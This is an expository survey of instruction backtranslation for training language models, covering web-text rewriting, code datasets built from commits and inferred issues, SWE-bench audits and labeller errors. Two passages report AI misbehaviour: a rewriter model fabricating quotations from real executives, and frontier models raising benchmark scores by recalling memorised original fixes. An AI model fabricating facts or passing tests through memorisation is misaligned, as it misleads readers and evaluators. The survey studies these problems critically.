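Nguyen and colleagues took their documents from Dolma, an open collection of web text that its developers had already cleaned. Humpback's source, ClueWeb, requires paid access and hand-written rules for cutting passages out of web pages. Nguyen and colleagues used the part of Dolma with the best perplexity scores and dropped documents that were nearly too long for Llama 2 to read. Like Li and colleagues, they trained a backward and a forward model on Open Assistant pairs, but started from Llama 2 70B. The forward model gave 13.6% of the candidate pairs the top score of 5.

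Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's chat-tuned model, rewrote the drafts. Its instructions were to stay as close as possible to the draft, copy text where it could and try not to add facts, but also to write an engaging answer that reflected expert knowledge, "as if written by an AI Assistant". A model can't fully follow both sets of instructions when the draft is thin or badly matched to the question.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the results and on several existing datasets. The first column of scores below comes from the 2023 version of AlpacaEval. The other two come from the later version, which has a stronger baseline and corrects for length, and each uses a different model as judge.

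| Training data | Pairs | Win rate, 2023 version | Length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Length-controlled, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, filtered only | 51,200 | 87.42% | 16.71% | 17.66% |
| Dolma, rewritten only | 51,200 | 90.52% | 17.44% | 21.54% |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.74% | 16.68% | 19.09% |
| Humpback's data | 41,800 | 88.18% | 15.93% | 18.39% |
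| ShareGPT (users' chats with ChatGPT) | 51,200 | 88.56% | 18.42% | 19.14% |
| Dolma, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.22% | 17.90% | 17.55% |
| Same instructions, distilled answers | 25,600 | 87.58% | 17.80% | 17.50% |

In the 2023 version, rewriting every pair worked better than keeping only the best pairs unchanged, and doing both worked best. Nguyen and colleagues found the same order when they trained the 7B model on the three Dolma datasets, with 71.70% for keeping the best pairs, 73.44% for rewriting every pair and 74.38% for doing both.

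Rewriting probably works without a filter because the rewriter changes the text to fit the instruction. A poor guess by the labeller therefore produces fewer mismatched pairs than in ordinary backtranslation, where the text stays fixed. But the guess also determines which parts of the human text the rewriter keeps. If the labeller writes a plain request for a recipe to match the soup passage, the rewriter is likely to delete the details about the grandmother.

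### What rewriting adds and removes

The last two rows of the table compare rewriting with distillation. Nguyen and colleagues took 25,600 inferred instructions and had Llama-2-70B-chat either rewrite the matching web text or answer without seeing it. The model trained on the rewritten text scored 2.6 points higher, so the web text seems to have contributed something that the chat model lacked.

In one of their examples, the labeller asked when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe, and whether anyone had recorded the tour. The web page dates the tour to November 1990 and describes two recordings, and the rewritten answer gives all of this correctly. The chat model on its own put the tour in 1971 and described recordings of Tchaikovsky and Shostakovich that don't match the page. But the rewriter also kept an irrelevant paragraph congratulating the conductor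 Bernard Haitink on an award.

In another example, the source is a sardonic article about San Jose's light rail. Its author recalls thinking in 1990 that it was odd to run trains along a pavement, and follows one set of figures with "but ouch." The rewriter kept many of the figures but dropped the recollection and the jokes, and added a final paragraph that begins "In conclusion". The distilled answer lists eight generic reasons why people might not take trains and includes no figures. A reader looking for information might choose the rewritten version, but anyone collecting examples of good prose would choose the original.

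The rewriter also invented content. One pair, which had the top score before rewriting, matches an instruction to write a press release about Apple buying the music app Shazam with a one-sentence source text. The rewritten version is a full press release with quotations from the chief executives of both companies, none of which is in the source. A forward model trained on this pair would learn to make up quotations from real people.

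After rewriting, the output is no longer *known by construction*. An error in the inferred instruction can change the output, and the rewriter can add its own errors. The data also becomes more like the forward translation that Bogoychev and Sennrich tested, in which machine-written targets reduced fluency.

Nguyen and colleagues used MAUVE to measure how much rewriting had changed the text. MAUVE scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. It uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how the two collections are spread across the clusters. Two separate batches of distilled answers scored 0.960 against each other. Compared with distilled answers to the same instructions, the original web texts scored 0.0338 and the rewritten texts scored 0.340.

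Rewriting therefore makes the text much more like the chat model's own writing, but a clear difference remains. The scale isn't linear, so a score of 0.340 doesn't mean the text has moved a third of the way. Nguyen and colleagues say the rewritten texts lie between the web texts and the distilled ones, but they report no score comparing the rewritten text with the original web text, so how much of the human style is left can't be determined from the scores.

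Nguyen and colleagues used an automatic tagger to count the distinct topics and intentions in each answer. They found an average of 8.3 in the filtered web texts, 6.6 after rewriting, and between 4.4 and 5.2 in datasets distilled from OpenAI's models. Rewriting also slightly reduced the number of unique three-word sequences, but the rewritten texts still had far more than the distilled answers. The web text evidently keeps much of its variety of content after rewriting, but neither count measures voice.

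### How much of the gain comes from the judge

The rewriting prompt specifies the style of an AI assistant, and an AI assistant then judges the result. Some of the measured improvement could come from this match in style. Several of Nguyen and colleagues' results are relevant to this possibility.

The distilled answers are the most assistant-like, yet in the 2023 version of the test they scored below the rewritten ones. A judge that rewarded only assistant style should have preferred the distilled answers, so style can't be the whole explanation, at least for that version.

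The length-controlled scores are much less favourable to rewriting. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the model trained on filtered text scored 16.71% before rewriting and 16.68% after it. Rewriting's advantage over distillation shrank to 0.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.05 with Claude 3 Opus. With Claude as the judge, models trained on rewritten text still scored higher than the one trained on filtered web text, by 1.4 points when the rewritten text was filtered and 3.9 when it was not. Nguyen and colleagues put little weight on any of these scores, because they fall in a narrow range and the length correction may favour models trained on GPT-4's outputs. Their caution is fair, but it also means that the later test gives no good evidence that rewriting beats distillation.

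Models trained on the rewritten data were worse when the rewriter was a smaller chat model or a base model fine-tuned only on the Open Assistant pairs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a good rewriter may need a lot of knowledge. If so, part of what the trained model gains is distilled from the rewriter.

Training on unaltered text gave slightly better results on multiple-choice tests, which need no judge. The 70B model trained on filtered web text scored 68.1 on HellaSwag and 62.8 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while the one trained on the rewritten version scored 66.8 and 61.4. In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four sentences comes next in a description. The correct answer is always the real sentence, so a model trained on human text may have an advantage.

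Rewriting probably helps when training a general assistant, but less than the 2023 win rates suggest. These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether it helps with stories or essays. In later work on literary fiction, readers preferred models trained on unaltered books.

### Accurate text and invented facts

Chen and colleagues also argue that answers based on human documents contain fewer invented facts than answers a model writes without a source document. An annotator checked 50 pairs per dataset and found factual errors in 12% of answers each for DoG-Instruct and the Humpback copy, and 14% for LongForm, compared with 18% for Evol-Instruct and 22% for Alpaca-GPT-4, which are both machine-written. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive because the difference is between six or seven answers with errors and nine or eleven.

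However, accurate training data doesn't guarantee an accurate model. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They scored biographies by the share of claims that a fact-checking system could support. On test subjects, the model scored 39.1 from memory and 55.4 with documents. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies. The copy trained on the more accurate set scored lower, at 35.7 against 37.9. It got about as many facts right as the other copy but made two more errors per biography.

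They attribute this to facts in the retrieved documents that the model had never learned. Training on such facts teaches the model to make specific claims whether or not it has learned the facts behind them. Human-written text has the same problem, because its writers didn't know what a given model would have learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with short factual questions. They counted a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2 never produced it when sampled repeatedly with ten different prompts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but they did damage once the model had learned them. Of the test questions the model had known best before this training, a copy trained only on unknown facts correctly answered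 95.6% when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

This makes the risk look fairly small for instruction backtranslation as developers have practised it. Nguyen and colleagues trained their larger 70B models for 1,600 steps of 32 examples each, about one pass through the data. But a web passage contains many more facts than a one-line answer, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that web text could make a model invent more, though they did not test for it.

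In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on facts it had known as it learned new ones. Penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points. Training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca caused a loss of 7.4 points, which the penalty reduced to 1.7 without making the model a worse assistant. Another model wrote Alpaca's answers, so replacing human text with machine text does not avoid the problem.

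Kaplan and colleagues trace the loss mainly to interference between similar names. When the model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Attaching the same kinds of facts to random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. Web text is closer to the harmful case because it is full of names that resemble each other.

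In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the human-written answers in 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant. They split each answer into individual claims, had a stronger model write five questions about each factual claim, and counted the claim as known if a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer the questions consistently. About 79% of the factual claims met this test. A rewriter then deleted the unknown claims while preserving the answer's style, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained.

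When the resulting model wrote biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. In a controlled version with equal numbers of examples and refusals, evidence supported 51.8% of claims when the training answers contained only known facts, 39.5% when half the facts were known, and 39.1% when none were. Removing unfamiliar facts thus had no visible benefit in this experiment unless the researchers removed nearly all of them. Becker and colleagues also tried FLAME's remedy, which uses the model's own answers for factual requests, and it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

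Most of this matters much less for fiction. Lin and colleagues kept human answers for requests that don't depend on facts, giving the example of a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Removing unfamiliar facts from fiction may even do harm. Becker and colleagues' model refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, and most of the refused prompts were creative-writing tasks.

### Real requests matched to documents at pretraining scale

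Nguyen and colleagues also compared their inferred instructions with instructions from other sources. They took 12,800 instructions from each dataset and replaced the existing answers with new ones from Llama-2-70B-chat, so that only the instructions differed. They then trained Llama 2 7B on each set. Filtered inferred instructions produced better models than the machine-written instructions of Alpaca and Self-Instruct, but worse ones than real users' messages from ShareGPT. Real messages tend to be much longer, so the team repeated the test with shorter ones that averaged the same 69 tokens as the inferred instructions, and the real messages still produced better models.

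This test measures how useful an instruction is for getting answers from a chat model, but not whether the instruction fits the text it came from. Still, it suggests that labellers write requests somewhat differently from real users, and that real requests would be worth using if someone could match them to documents.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) did this on a very large scale. They collected about 21.5 million real queries and prompts from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing datasets. A small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing the specific parts with blanks, as in "Compare and contrast [entity A] and [entity B]". It also described the kind of document that could answer each template. A retrieval system then found six templates for each web document, some matched to the whole text and some to parts of it.

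Another small model filled in the blanks and assembled an answer from the document. It could add a few words or rephrase slightly, but at least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the source. To copy a passage, the model wrote only its first and last few words, and a program filled in the middle. Finally, a judge model removed pairs that scored below 4 out of 5. One collection of documents yielded about 1.08 billion instructions.

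This is a compromise between keeping the text and rewriting it. The sentences remain mostly human, but a model selects which ones to use, so an answer can omit the grandmother without paraphrasing the recipe. Patel and colleagues also used the pairs for pretraining, when models learn most of their facts. The warnings about unfamiliar facts come from fine-tuning experiments and may not apply to pretraining.

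The models have 1.8 billion parameters each and were trained from scratch on equal numbers of tokens, about 300 billion each in the main comparison. MixEval is a set of questions with reference answers. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the FineInstructions model in a direct comparison, after correcting for length.

| Pretraining data | MixEval | FineInstructions' win rate against it |
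|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 63.6% |
| Documents rephrased by a model | 22.8% | 65.1% |
| Documents with generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC (a mixture of rewriting methods) | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | – |

Training on excerpts from human text paired with realistic instructions gave better results than training on model-rephrased documents, which did worse than the originals on MixEval. This is some evidence that human text doesn't have to be reworded to be useful. But the datasets differ in format as well as wording. The FineInstructions model saw requests with answers throughout its training, while the model trained on original documents was tested without separate fine-tuning. Developers would normally fine-tune such a model first, which could close much of the gap.

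The selection of requests also limits what a model can learn about writing from this dataset. About half of the instructions come from templates based on search-engine questions and 27% from Reddit questions. Documents that answer search queries are easy to find on the web, but few such queries would lead to a short story. The pipeline also favours passages that explain something and skips what Patel and colleagues call less educational content. Complex templates were hard to match and fill in, and the finished model tends to give long answers whatever the question.

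## 2023 to 2026: instructions for existing code

Developers can check code automatically by running it, which they cannot do with recipes or essays. Software projects usually include *unit tests*, short programs that call a piece of code with a given input and compare the result with the expected one. If an existing function has tests, a developer can use them to check both that function and any new solution that a model writes.

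Only the code in each pair can be run, though, because the instruction is in ordinary language, whether a person or a model wrote it. The datasets below also differ a lot in which parts existed before a model was involved, so "existing code" can mean several things.

### Commit messages as ready-made instructions

Programmers save changes to their code as *commits*, which record the code before and after the change and a short message describing it. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the message as the instruction, the old code as its input and the new code as the output. People wrote both the instruction and the output, so this method needs no labeller.

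Muennighoff and colleagues collected almost 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages, using only commits that changed a single file so that the messages would be specific. Many commit messages still make poor instructions, so they filtered the data to produce CommitPackFT. It has 742,273 examples whose messages contain several words, start with a capitalised command such as "Verify", and don't refer to anything outside the commit. These filters check that the request is well formed but don't test whether the new code works.

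They fine-tuned StarCoder, an open 16-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 of these commits and 8,587 Open Assistant dialogues. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems scored with unit tests, the model then solved 46.2% at the first attempt, up from 33.6%. The other instruction datasets they tried improved this score by similar amounts. The commits helped more with fixing functions that had a planted bug, where the average score across six languages rose from 13.4% to 27.0%. Open Assistant data alone raised the repair score much less. About a fifth of the Python commits were bug fixes, so the commits helped most with a kind of task they included.

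### Code summarised into requests

In *InverseCoder*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) inferred new instructions for code that already had instructions. They started with about 110,000 instruction-code pairs written entirely by GPT-4. The code existed before the new instructions, but it was machine-written and could contain mistakes.

They extracted the code from each answer and had a smaller model, itself fine-tuned on the original pairs, write ten descriptions of what each piece of code did. The same model then judged whether the code correctly answered each description. Small coding models are unreliable at following detailed grading rules, so Wu and colleagues used the raw scores z that the model gave to "YES" and "NO" as the first word of its reply:

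score = exp(z_YES) / (exp(z_YES) + exp(z_NO))

They kept the highest-scoring description for each piece of code, which gave 90,363 new pairs, and ran no tests on them. Training on the new pairs and then on the original ones raised a 6.7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, from 73.2% to 76.8%, or about six more of the 164 problems. The gain is small but probably real, since two other models improved by 3.1 and 3.7 points.

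Wu and colleagues chose this direction because they expected models to be better at describing code than at writing it. To test this, they had two models describe the reference solutions to 378 simple Python problems, and GPT-4 wrote new programs from those descriptions alone. The new programs passed the tests in 74.3% and 79.0% of cases. When the two models wrote programs themselves from the original problem statements, 62.4% and 70.2% passed. The comparison favours describing, because GPT-4 is a better programmer than either model and Wu and colleagues dropped problems for which it produced no working code.

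The experiment is more useful as a test of the descriptions. If someone who sees only the description can rebuild a program that passes the tests, the description must have included most of what mattered. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a model explains a function and then rewrites it from its own explanation. They deleted any stretch of 20 or more characters copied from the code and limited the explanation to the length of the original description. GPT-4 succeeded on 64.6% of the Python functions, compared with 86.6% when it worked from the original human descriptions. So even when explaining functions a few lines long, a capable model in 2023 often left out something it later needed.

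### Snippets used only as inspiration

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Magicoder*, also started from human code but kept almost none of it. In their method, *OSS-Instruct*, they took 1 to 15 consecutive lines at random from a public source file and prompted ChatGPT to write a programming problem inspired by them, along with a solution. In one example, the snippet was a single command that ran a script named "makeErrorFile". ChatGPT turned this into a request for a Python program that generates an error file from a dataset, then wrote the program.

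The model wrote both the problem and the solution in such a pair, so nothing in it is known by construction. This is distillation, and the human code is used to vary the subject matter. Wei and colleagues removed duplicates but deliberately kept incomplete solutions because they thought a model could still learn from them.

Training on 75,000 pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama from 34.1% to 55.5% on HumanEval+, and from 29.6% to 37.8% on a test covering six other programming languages. Wei and colleagues separately trained the original model on 75,000 human-written functions from the same collection of files, using the programmers' own comments as instructions. Its HumanEval+ score stayed at 34.1%, and its score on the other languages fell to 24.1%.

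This is weaker evidence against training on existing human code than it looks. Many code comments are notes to colleagues rather than instructions, and Wei and colleagues themselves blame noise and inconsistency in the pairs. They did not have a model infer better instructions for the same functions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad instructions from that of bad code. Humpback had similar trouble with unfiltered web pairs, and the cause was equally unclear.

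### Commits turned into issues for coding agents

By 2025 researchers were training *coding agents*, models that work through a whole project over many steps by searching and editing files and running commands. Each training task needs the project's files, a description of a problem and tests for the solution. The obvious source is GitHub, where programmers share projects and users report problems as *issues*, but most commits have no matching issue, so a labeller can write one.

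Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built 8,135 such tasks as follows:

1. They selected small commits that seemed to fix or improve something, with at most 100 edited lines outside the test files.
2. They reconstructed an environment in which the old version of the project would run.
3. They looked for tests that failed on the old code and passed on the new code. Where a commit had none, a model wrote some with the real fix in front of it.
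4. A labeller wrote an issue after reading the commit message, the code change, the tests and the test results.

Jain and colleagues found that a labeller often wrote vague issues if it read only the code change. Showing it the failing tests as well made the issues more precise. They also told it to describe the bug and the expected behaviour without revealing the solution.

Execution confirms that the human fix passes the tests, but the forward model learns from another model's solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and Jain and colleagues kept 3,321 attempts that passed, covering 2,048 tasks. They then trained Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B to reproduce Claude's steps. The existing commit supplies only the task and the tests, so this is again distillation, except that the tests filter out failed attempts.

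The trained model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. A model with the same base, trained on an earlier set of tasks with human-written issues called SWE-Gym, solved 20.6%. Some of the difference must come from the amount of training data, since the SWE-Gym model had only 491 examples.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used models and simple editing rules to add bugs to working code from 128 projects. Yang and colleagues kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail. The original code is then a known solution. This gave 50,137 tasks, only 2,344 of which came from undoing real changes. A labeller could write an issue for each task from the buggy edit, one failing test and the test output. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

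Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, made the faults more realistic by reversing 13,407 real bug fixes and training a 9-billion-parameter model on them to turn correct code into faulty code. In a second version, which applies instruction backtranslation to making bugs, a stronger model read each reversed fix and wrote instructions for making that change. The smaller model learned to write such instructions for new code, and another model carried them out. As in SWE-smith, each bug had to break a passing test before a labeller described it.

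Four coding agents solved 32% to 48% of the tasks from the first version and 17% to 37% from the second, compared with 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that the tasks are challenging. They may well be, but agents also fail when an issue omits something the tests require, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

### Inferred issues compared with real ones

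On the face of it, inferred issues are as good for training as real ones. Jain and colleagues trained on 400 successful attempts from each kind of task and got 27.8% with inferred issues and 28.0% with real ones. Yang and colleagues took 600 tasks made by undoing real changes and varied only the issue text. Claude attempted all the tasks, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 259 successful attempts from each set:

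| Issue text | Claude's successful attempts | Trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Stock template | 259 | 6.4% |
| Code and output of a failing test | 390 | 7.3% |
| Inferred by a labeller | 328 | 7.7% |
| Original human text | 319 | 7.8% |

The scores have margins of 1.5 to 1.9 points, so they barely separate human issues from a stock template. This is partly because the training set includes only successful attempts, which excludes issues too vague for Claude to solve the task. The middle column is more informative, showing that Claude solved about as many tasks from inferred issues as from real ones, and considerably fewer from the template.

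This is good evidence that a labeller can match the average human bug report. But human bug reports are often incomplete too, so matching them is a modest standard when hidden tests determine whether a solution passes.

### A missing rounding rule

Suppose a weather app shows temperatures in whole degrees. Its code uses Python's `round`, which sends exact halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. A programmer replaces one line:

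```diff
 def display_temp(t):
-    return round(t)
+    return int(t + 0.5) if t >= 0 else int(t - 0.5)
```

Because `int` drops everything after the decimal point, the new code rounds halves away from zero. It turns 2.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −3. The programmer adds tests for 2.5, 3.5 and −2.5. A labeller reads all this and writes a perfectly natural issue:

> Temperatures ending in .5 are not always rounded correctly. For example, `display_temp(2.5)` returns 2, but the expected value is 3.

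An agent that sees the issue but not the tests might write `math.floor(t + 0.5)`, which rounds halves up. This is a standard convention, and JavaScript's built-in rounding function follows it.

| Input | Old code | Original commit | Agent's solution | Value in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −2.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The task passes validation because two of the three tests fail on the old code and all three pass on the new code. The agent's solution fixes the reported bug but fails the test for −2.5. The issue gives no reason to prefer −3 over −2.

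Let R(x) be the set of programs that a competent reader would accept as answers to instruction x, and let A(T) be the set of programs that pass tests T. Running the original program y shows that y is in A(T). The tests are fair only if every program in R(x) is also in A(T), and running one program can't establish that. Here the agent's solution is in R(x) but not in A(T).

The omission would do little harm in supervised fine-tuning on the commit, where the model would learn one of several acceptable answers. It becomes a problem when the tests score new attempts, because developers then discard or penalise sound solutions and reward agents that happen to guess the programmer's choice. Anyone who uses a known text to score new writing faces a similar problem, but without tests to reveal the mismatch.

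A better labeller could add "round halves away from zero". But labellers have instructions not to reveal the solution, and a rounding rule looks like part of the solution even though it is also a requirement. Labellers sometimes reveal too much, too. In one sample issue from R2E-Gym, about image thumbnails, the labeller says that two function calls happen in the wrong order, which nearly gives away the fix.

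Giving the agent the test itself would make the requirement clear. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude solved the most tasks when the issue contained a failing test. But the model trained on those attempts, in which the test already reproduced the bug, tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark runs, compared with 379 for the model trained with inferred issues.

### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

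Mismatches like this are common in real benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified pairs each issue with tests from the change that resolved it. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500, the ones its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem.

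They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the description. OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the others are sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty.

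One issue is a request for the tool pylint to include Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to create, so a solution that uses any other name fails before any tests run. Another task comes from a change that fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three problems, although the description mentions only one.

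OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. A model that has memorized the original solution can therefore raise its score by passing tests that the description does not give enough information to pass.

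OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of its 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. As in Verified, the faults included overly strict tests and descriptions that omitted requirements. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions, so A(T) contained programs not in R(x).

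The task descriptions in Verified are issues that people wrote on GitHub, and OpenAI attributes many of the faults in Pro to material that programmers had created for working with each other. Neither benchmark's descriptions came from instruction backtranslation, so the audits don't measure how often labellers leave out requirements. A labeller might even do better than the human reporters, who wrote before the tests existed, because it can read the tests and state what they require. The audits do show that even a carefully reviewed benchmark can contain tasks whose description, correct program and passing tests don't match.

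A solution that passes the tests may still be unacceptable to the people who run the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared SWE-bench's automatic scores with project maintainers' decisions about whether to accept the same changes. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic pass rate, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. Even known solutions can therefore lack qualities that the tests don't measure.

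A program can pass its tests even if the instruction written for it doesn't specify everything those tests require. Finding such gaps requires new solutions written from the instruction alone, and someone to judge whether each failure comes from a mistake in the solution or from a requirement the instruction left out.

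## 2024 to 2026: how good the inferred instructions are, and what their errors cost

Unlike a program written from an incomplete bug report, a story written from an incomplete request can't fail a test, so a labeller's mistake usually goes into the training data unnoticed. How much harm it does depends on the kind of mistake.

### What each kind of error teaches

Labellers make about six kinds of error. The table gives an example of each for the leek and potato soup passage, and what a forward model would tend to learn from many pairs with that error.

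| Error | Example | What the forward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Too vague | "Write something about food." | To take subject, form and voice from whatever is common in the collection |
| Too specific (leakage) | "Say to soften three leeks for fifteen minutes, add two potatoes and a litre of stock, and not blend it." | To turn notes into sentences, with little practice in choosing what to write |
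| Not answered by the text | "How long does leek soup keep in the fridge?" | To write about the general subject without answering |
| False premise | "What soup did your grandmother serve in her restaurant?" | To accept a mistaken assumption without comment |
| Phrased as no user would phrase it | "Compose a 55-word culinary text in a reminiscent register." | Little about the requests users do make |
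| Refers to an absent text | "Summarise the recipe above." | To behave as if it had read a document that nobody supplied |

As p(y) q(x | y) implies, the forward model will answer a vague request in the collection's most common style.

Leakage is harder to notice because it lowers the training loss. If the instruction mentions three leeks, the model can easily predict those words in the output, so the loss on them falls to nearly zero and the model learns little about how many leeks a soup needs. The lowest average loss a forward model can reach is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the text that remains once the instruction is known. Instructions that leak and instructions that are accurate without leaking both reduce this entropy, so a lower training loss is not evidence of better instructions.

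Some of the other errors are easy to find in real data. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025), in *MURI*, extended the LongForm method to 200 languages. In one of their Dutch pairs, the instruction asks how to celebrate a birthday with a product called TimeTools, but the text is promotional copy that never explains how. They also found requests to summarise or translate documents that weren't provided, so they removed every instruction containing "summarize" or "translate". This crude filter also discards reasonable requests, such as one to summarise the causes of a war, and misses any that begin "Based on the article".

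### One passage, three instructions

Take this passage of about 100 words:

> My father sold the boat the winter the ferry stopped. He drove it to the buyer's yard himself, on a borrowed trailer, at twenty miles an hour, with a queue of cars behind him. Nobody sounded a horn. At the yard he showed the man how to coax the choke, and then showed him again. The man paid in cash and counted it aloud. On the way home my father stopped at the slip, where there was nothing to do, and checked the tide table on the wall. "High water at six," he said, and we went home.

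A labeller could write any of these requests for it:

- Vague: "Write a short piece about a father."
- Balanced: "Write about 100 words, in plain first-person prose, about a father selling his boat. Let the reader see that he minds, but don't say so."
- Leaking: "Write about 100 words in which the narrator's father tows his boat to the buyer at twenty miles an hour, shows him the choke twice, then stops at the slip to check the tide table and says 'High water at six.'"

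| Decision | Vague | Balanced | Leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Open | Given | Given |
| Length and point of view | Mostly open | Given | Given |
| That he minds, and that nobody says so | Open | Given | Open |
| Which details show it | Open | Open | Given |
| Order of events and last line | Open | Open | Given |
| Wording of the rest | Open | Open | Mostly open |

The leaking instruction is the longest, but it leaves out the point of the passage, which is the feeling the writer wanted to convey. It reveals the writer's best ideas for conveying that feeling, the second demonstration of the choke and the useless look at the tide table. The balanced instruction states the aim and lets the writer work out how to achieve it. People who label bug reports face a similar choice between stating a requirement and revealing the fix.

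Whether a detail in an inferred instruction counts as leakage depends on whether the user would have supplied it. Someone who wants a family memory written up would supply the trailer, the choke and the tide table, because only they know what happened, and a model that turns those notes into good sentences is doing what they want. Someone who asks for a story expects the writer to invent such details, so including them in the instruction would be leakage.

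### Suri's ten constraints

Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024), in *Suri*, dealt with vagueness by asking the labeller for much more detail. They took 20,000 human-written texts, in about equal numbers from fan fiction, published books and web pages, and cut each to between 2,048 and 5,024 words. GPT-4-turbo read each text and wrote a main goal summarising the content, then about ten constraints. Each constraint concerns either content or style, such as tone or sentence structure. Some apply to most of the text, and others to something that happens once.

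The instructions average about 411 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the texts about 4,400, a ratio of more than ten to one. This is fairly close to the ratio in Humpback's selected pairs, which is 14 to one in characters. Ten constraints don't determine most of the sentences in a book chapter. But more than half of the constraints concern only content, and one sentence about a plot twist can reveal more than a paragraph about tone.

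Three annotators checked 30 pairs by highlighting the parts of the text that supported each constraint. On average, the texts fully met about 87% of the constraints and partly met the rest. With ten constraints per instruction, the text only partly meets about 1.3 of them. A forward model trained on such pairs may learn to follow parts of a request only loosely.

### Wrong instructions as negative examples

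*Preference training* usually shows a model two answers to one request and teaches it to favour the better one. Getting people to compare two texts of several thousand words is slow and unreliable, so Pham and colleagues compared two instructions for the same text. GPT-4-turbo kept the main goal of the original instruction but slightly changed each constraint so that the human-written text no longer satisfied it. This gave each text one instruction that fit it and one that didn't.

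Their method, *I-ORPO*, adds a second term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_OR = −log σ( log [ odds(y | x_w) / odds(y | x_l) ] )

Here y is the human text, x_w the correct instruction and x_l the corrupted one. The odds are P / (1 − P), where P is the probability the model assigns to the text, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Pham and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.4. The second term is small when the text is much more probable under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one. A model can lower the ordinary loss a lot by learning to write fluent chapters that ignore the constraints, but this doesn't reduce the second term.

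They trained one copy of Mistral 7B Instruct with I-ORPO and another with ordinary fine-tuning. The original model's texts averaged about 1,100 tokens, the I-ORPO copy's 5,100 and the fine-tuned copy's 4,800. They then checked how often each model gave the human text a higher probability under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one, where guessing would give 50%. With one constraint in each instruction, the original Mistral scored 62.5%, the fine-tuned copy 81.2% and the I-ORPO copy 98.4%.

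This large gain in telling instructions apart had almost no effect on following them. Annotators found that the I-ORPO model fully met 68% of the constraints in its instructions and the fine-tuned model 67%. However, they preferred the I-ORPO texts in 72% of comparisons for coherence, 73% for informativeness and 67% for readability. The fine-tuned model tended to repeat ideas and leave stories unfinished. Pham and colleagues attribute some of this to the human texts, many of which they had cut short.

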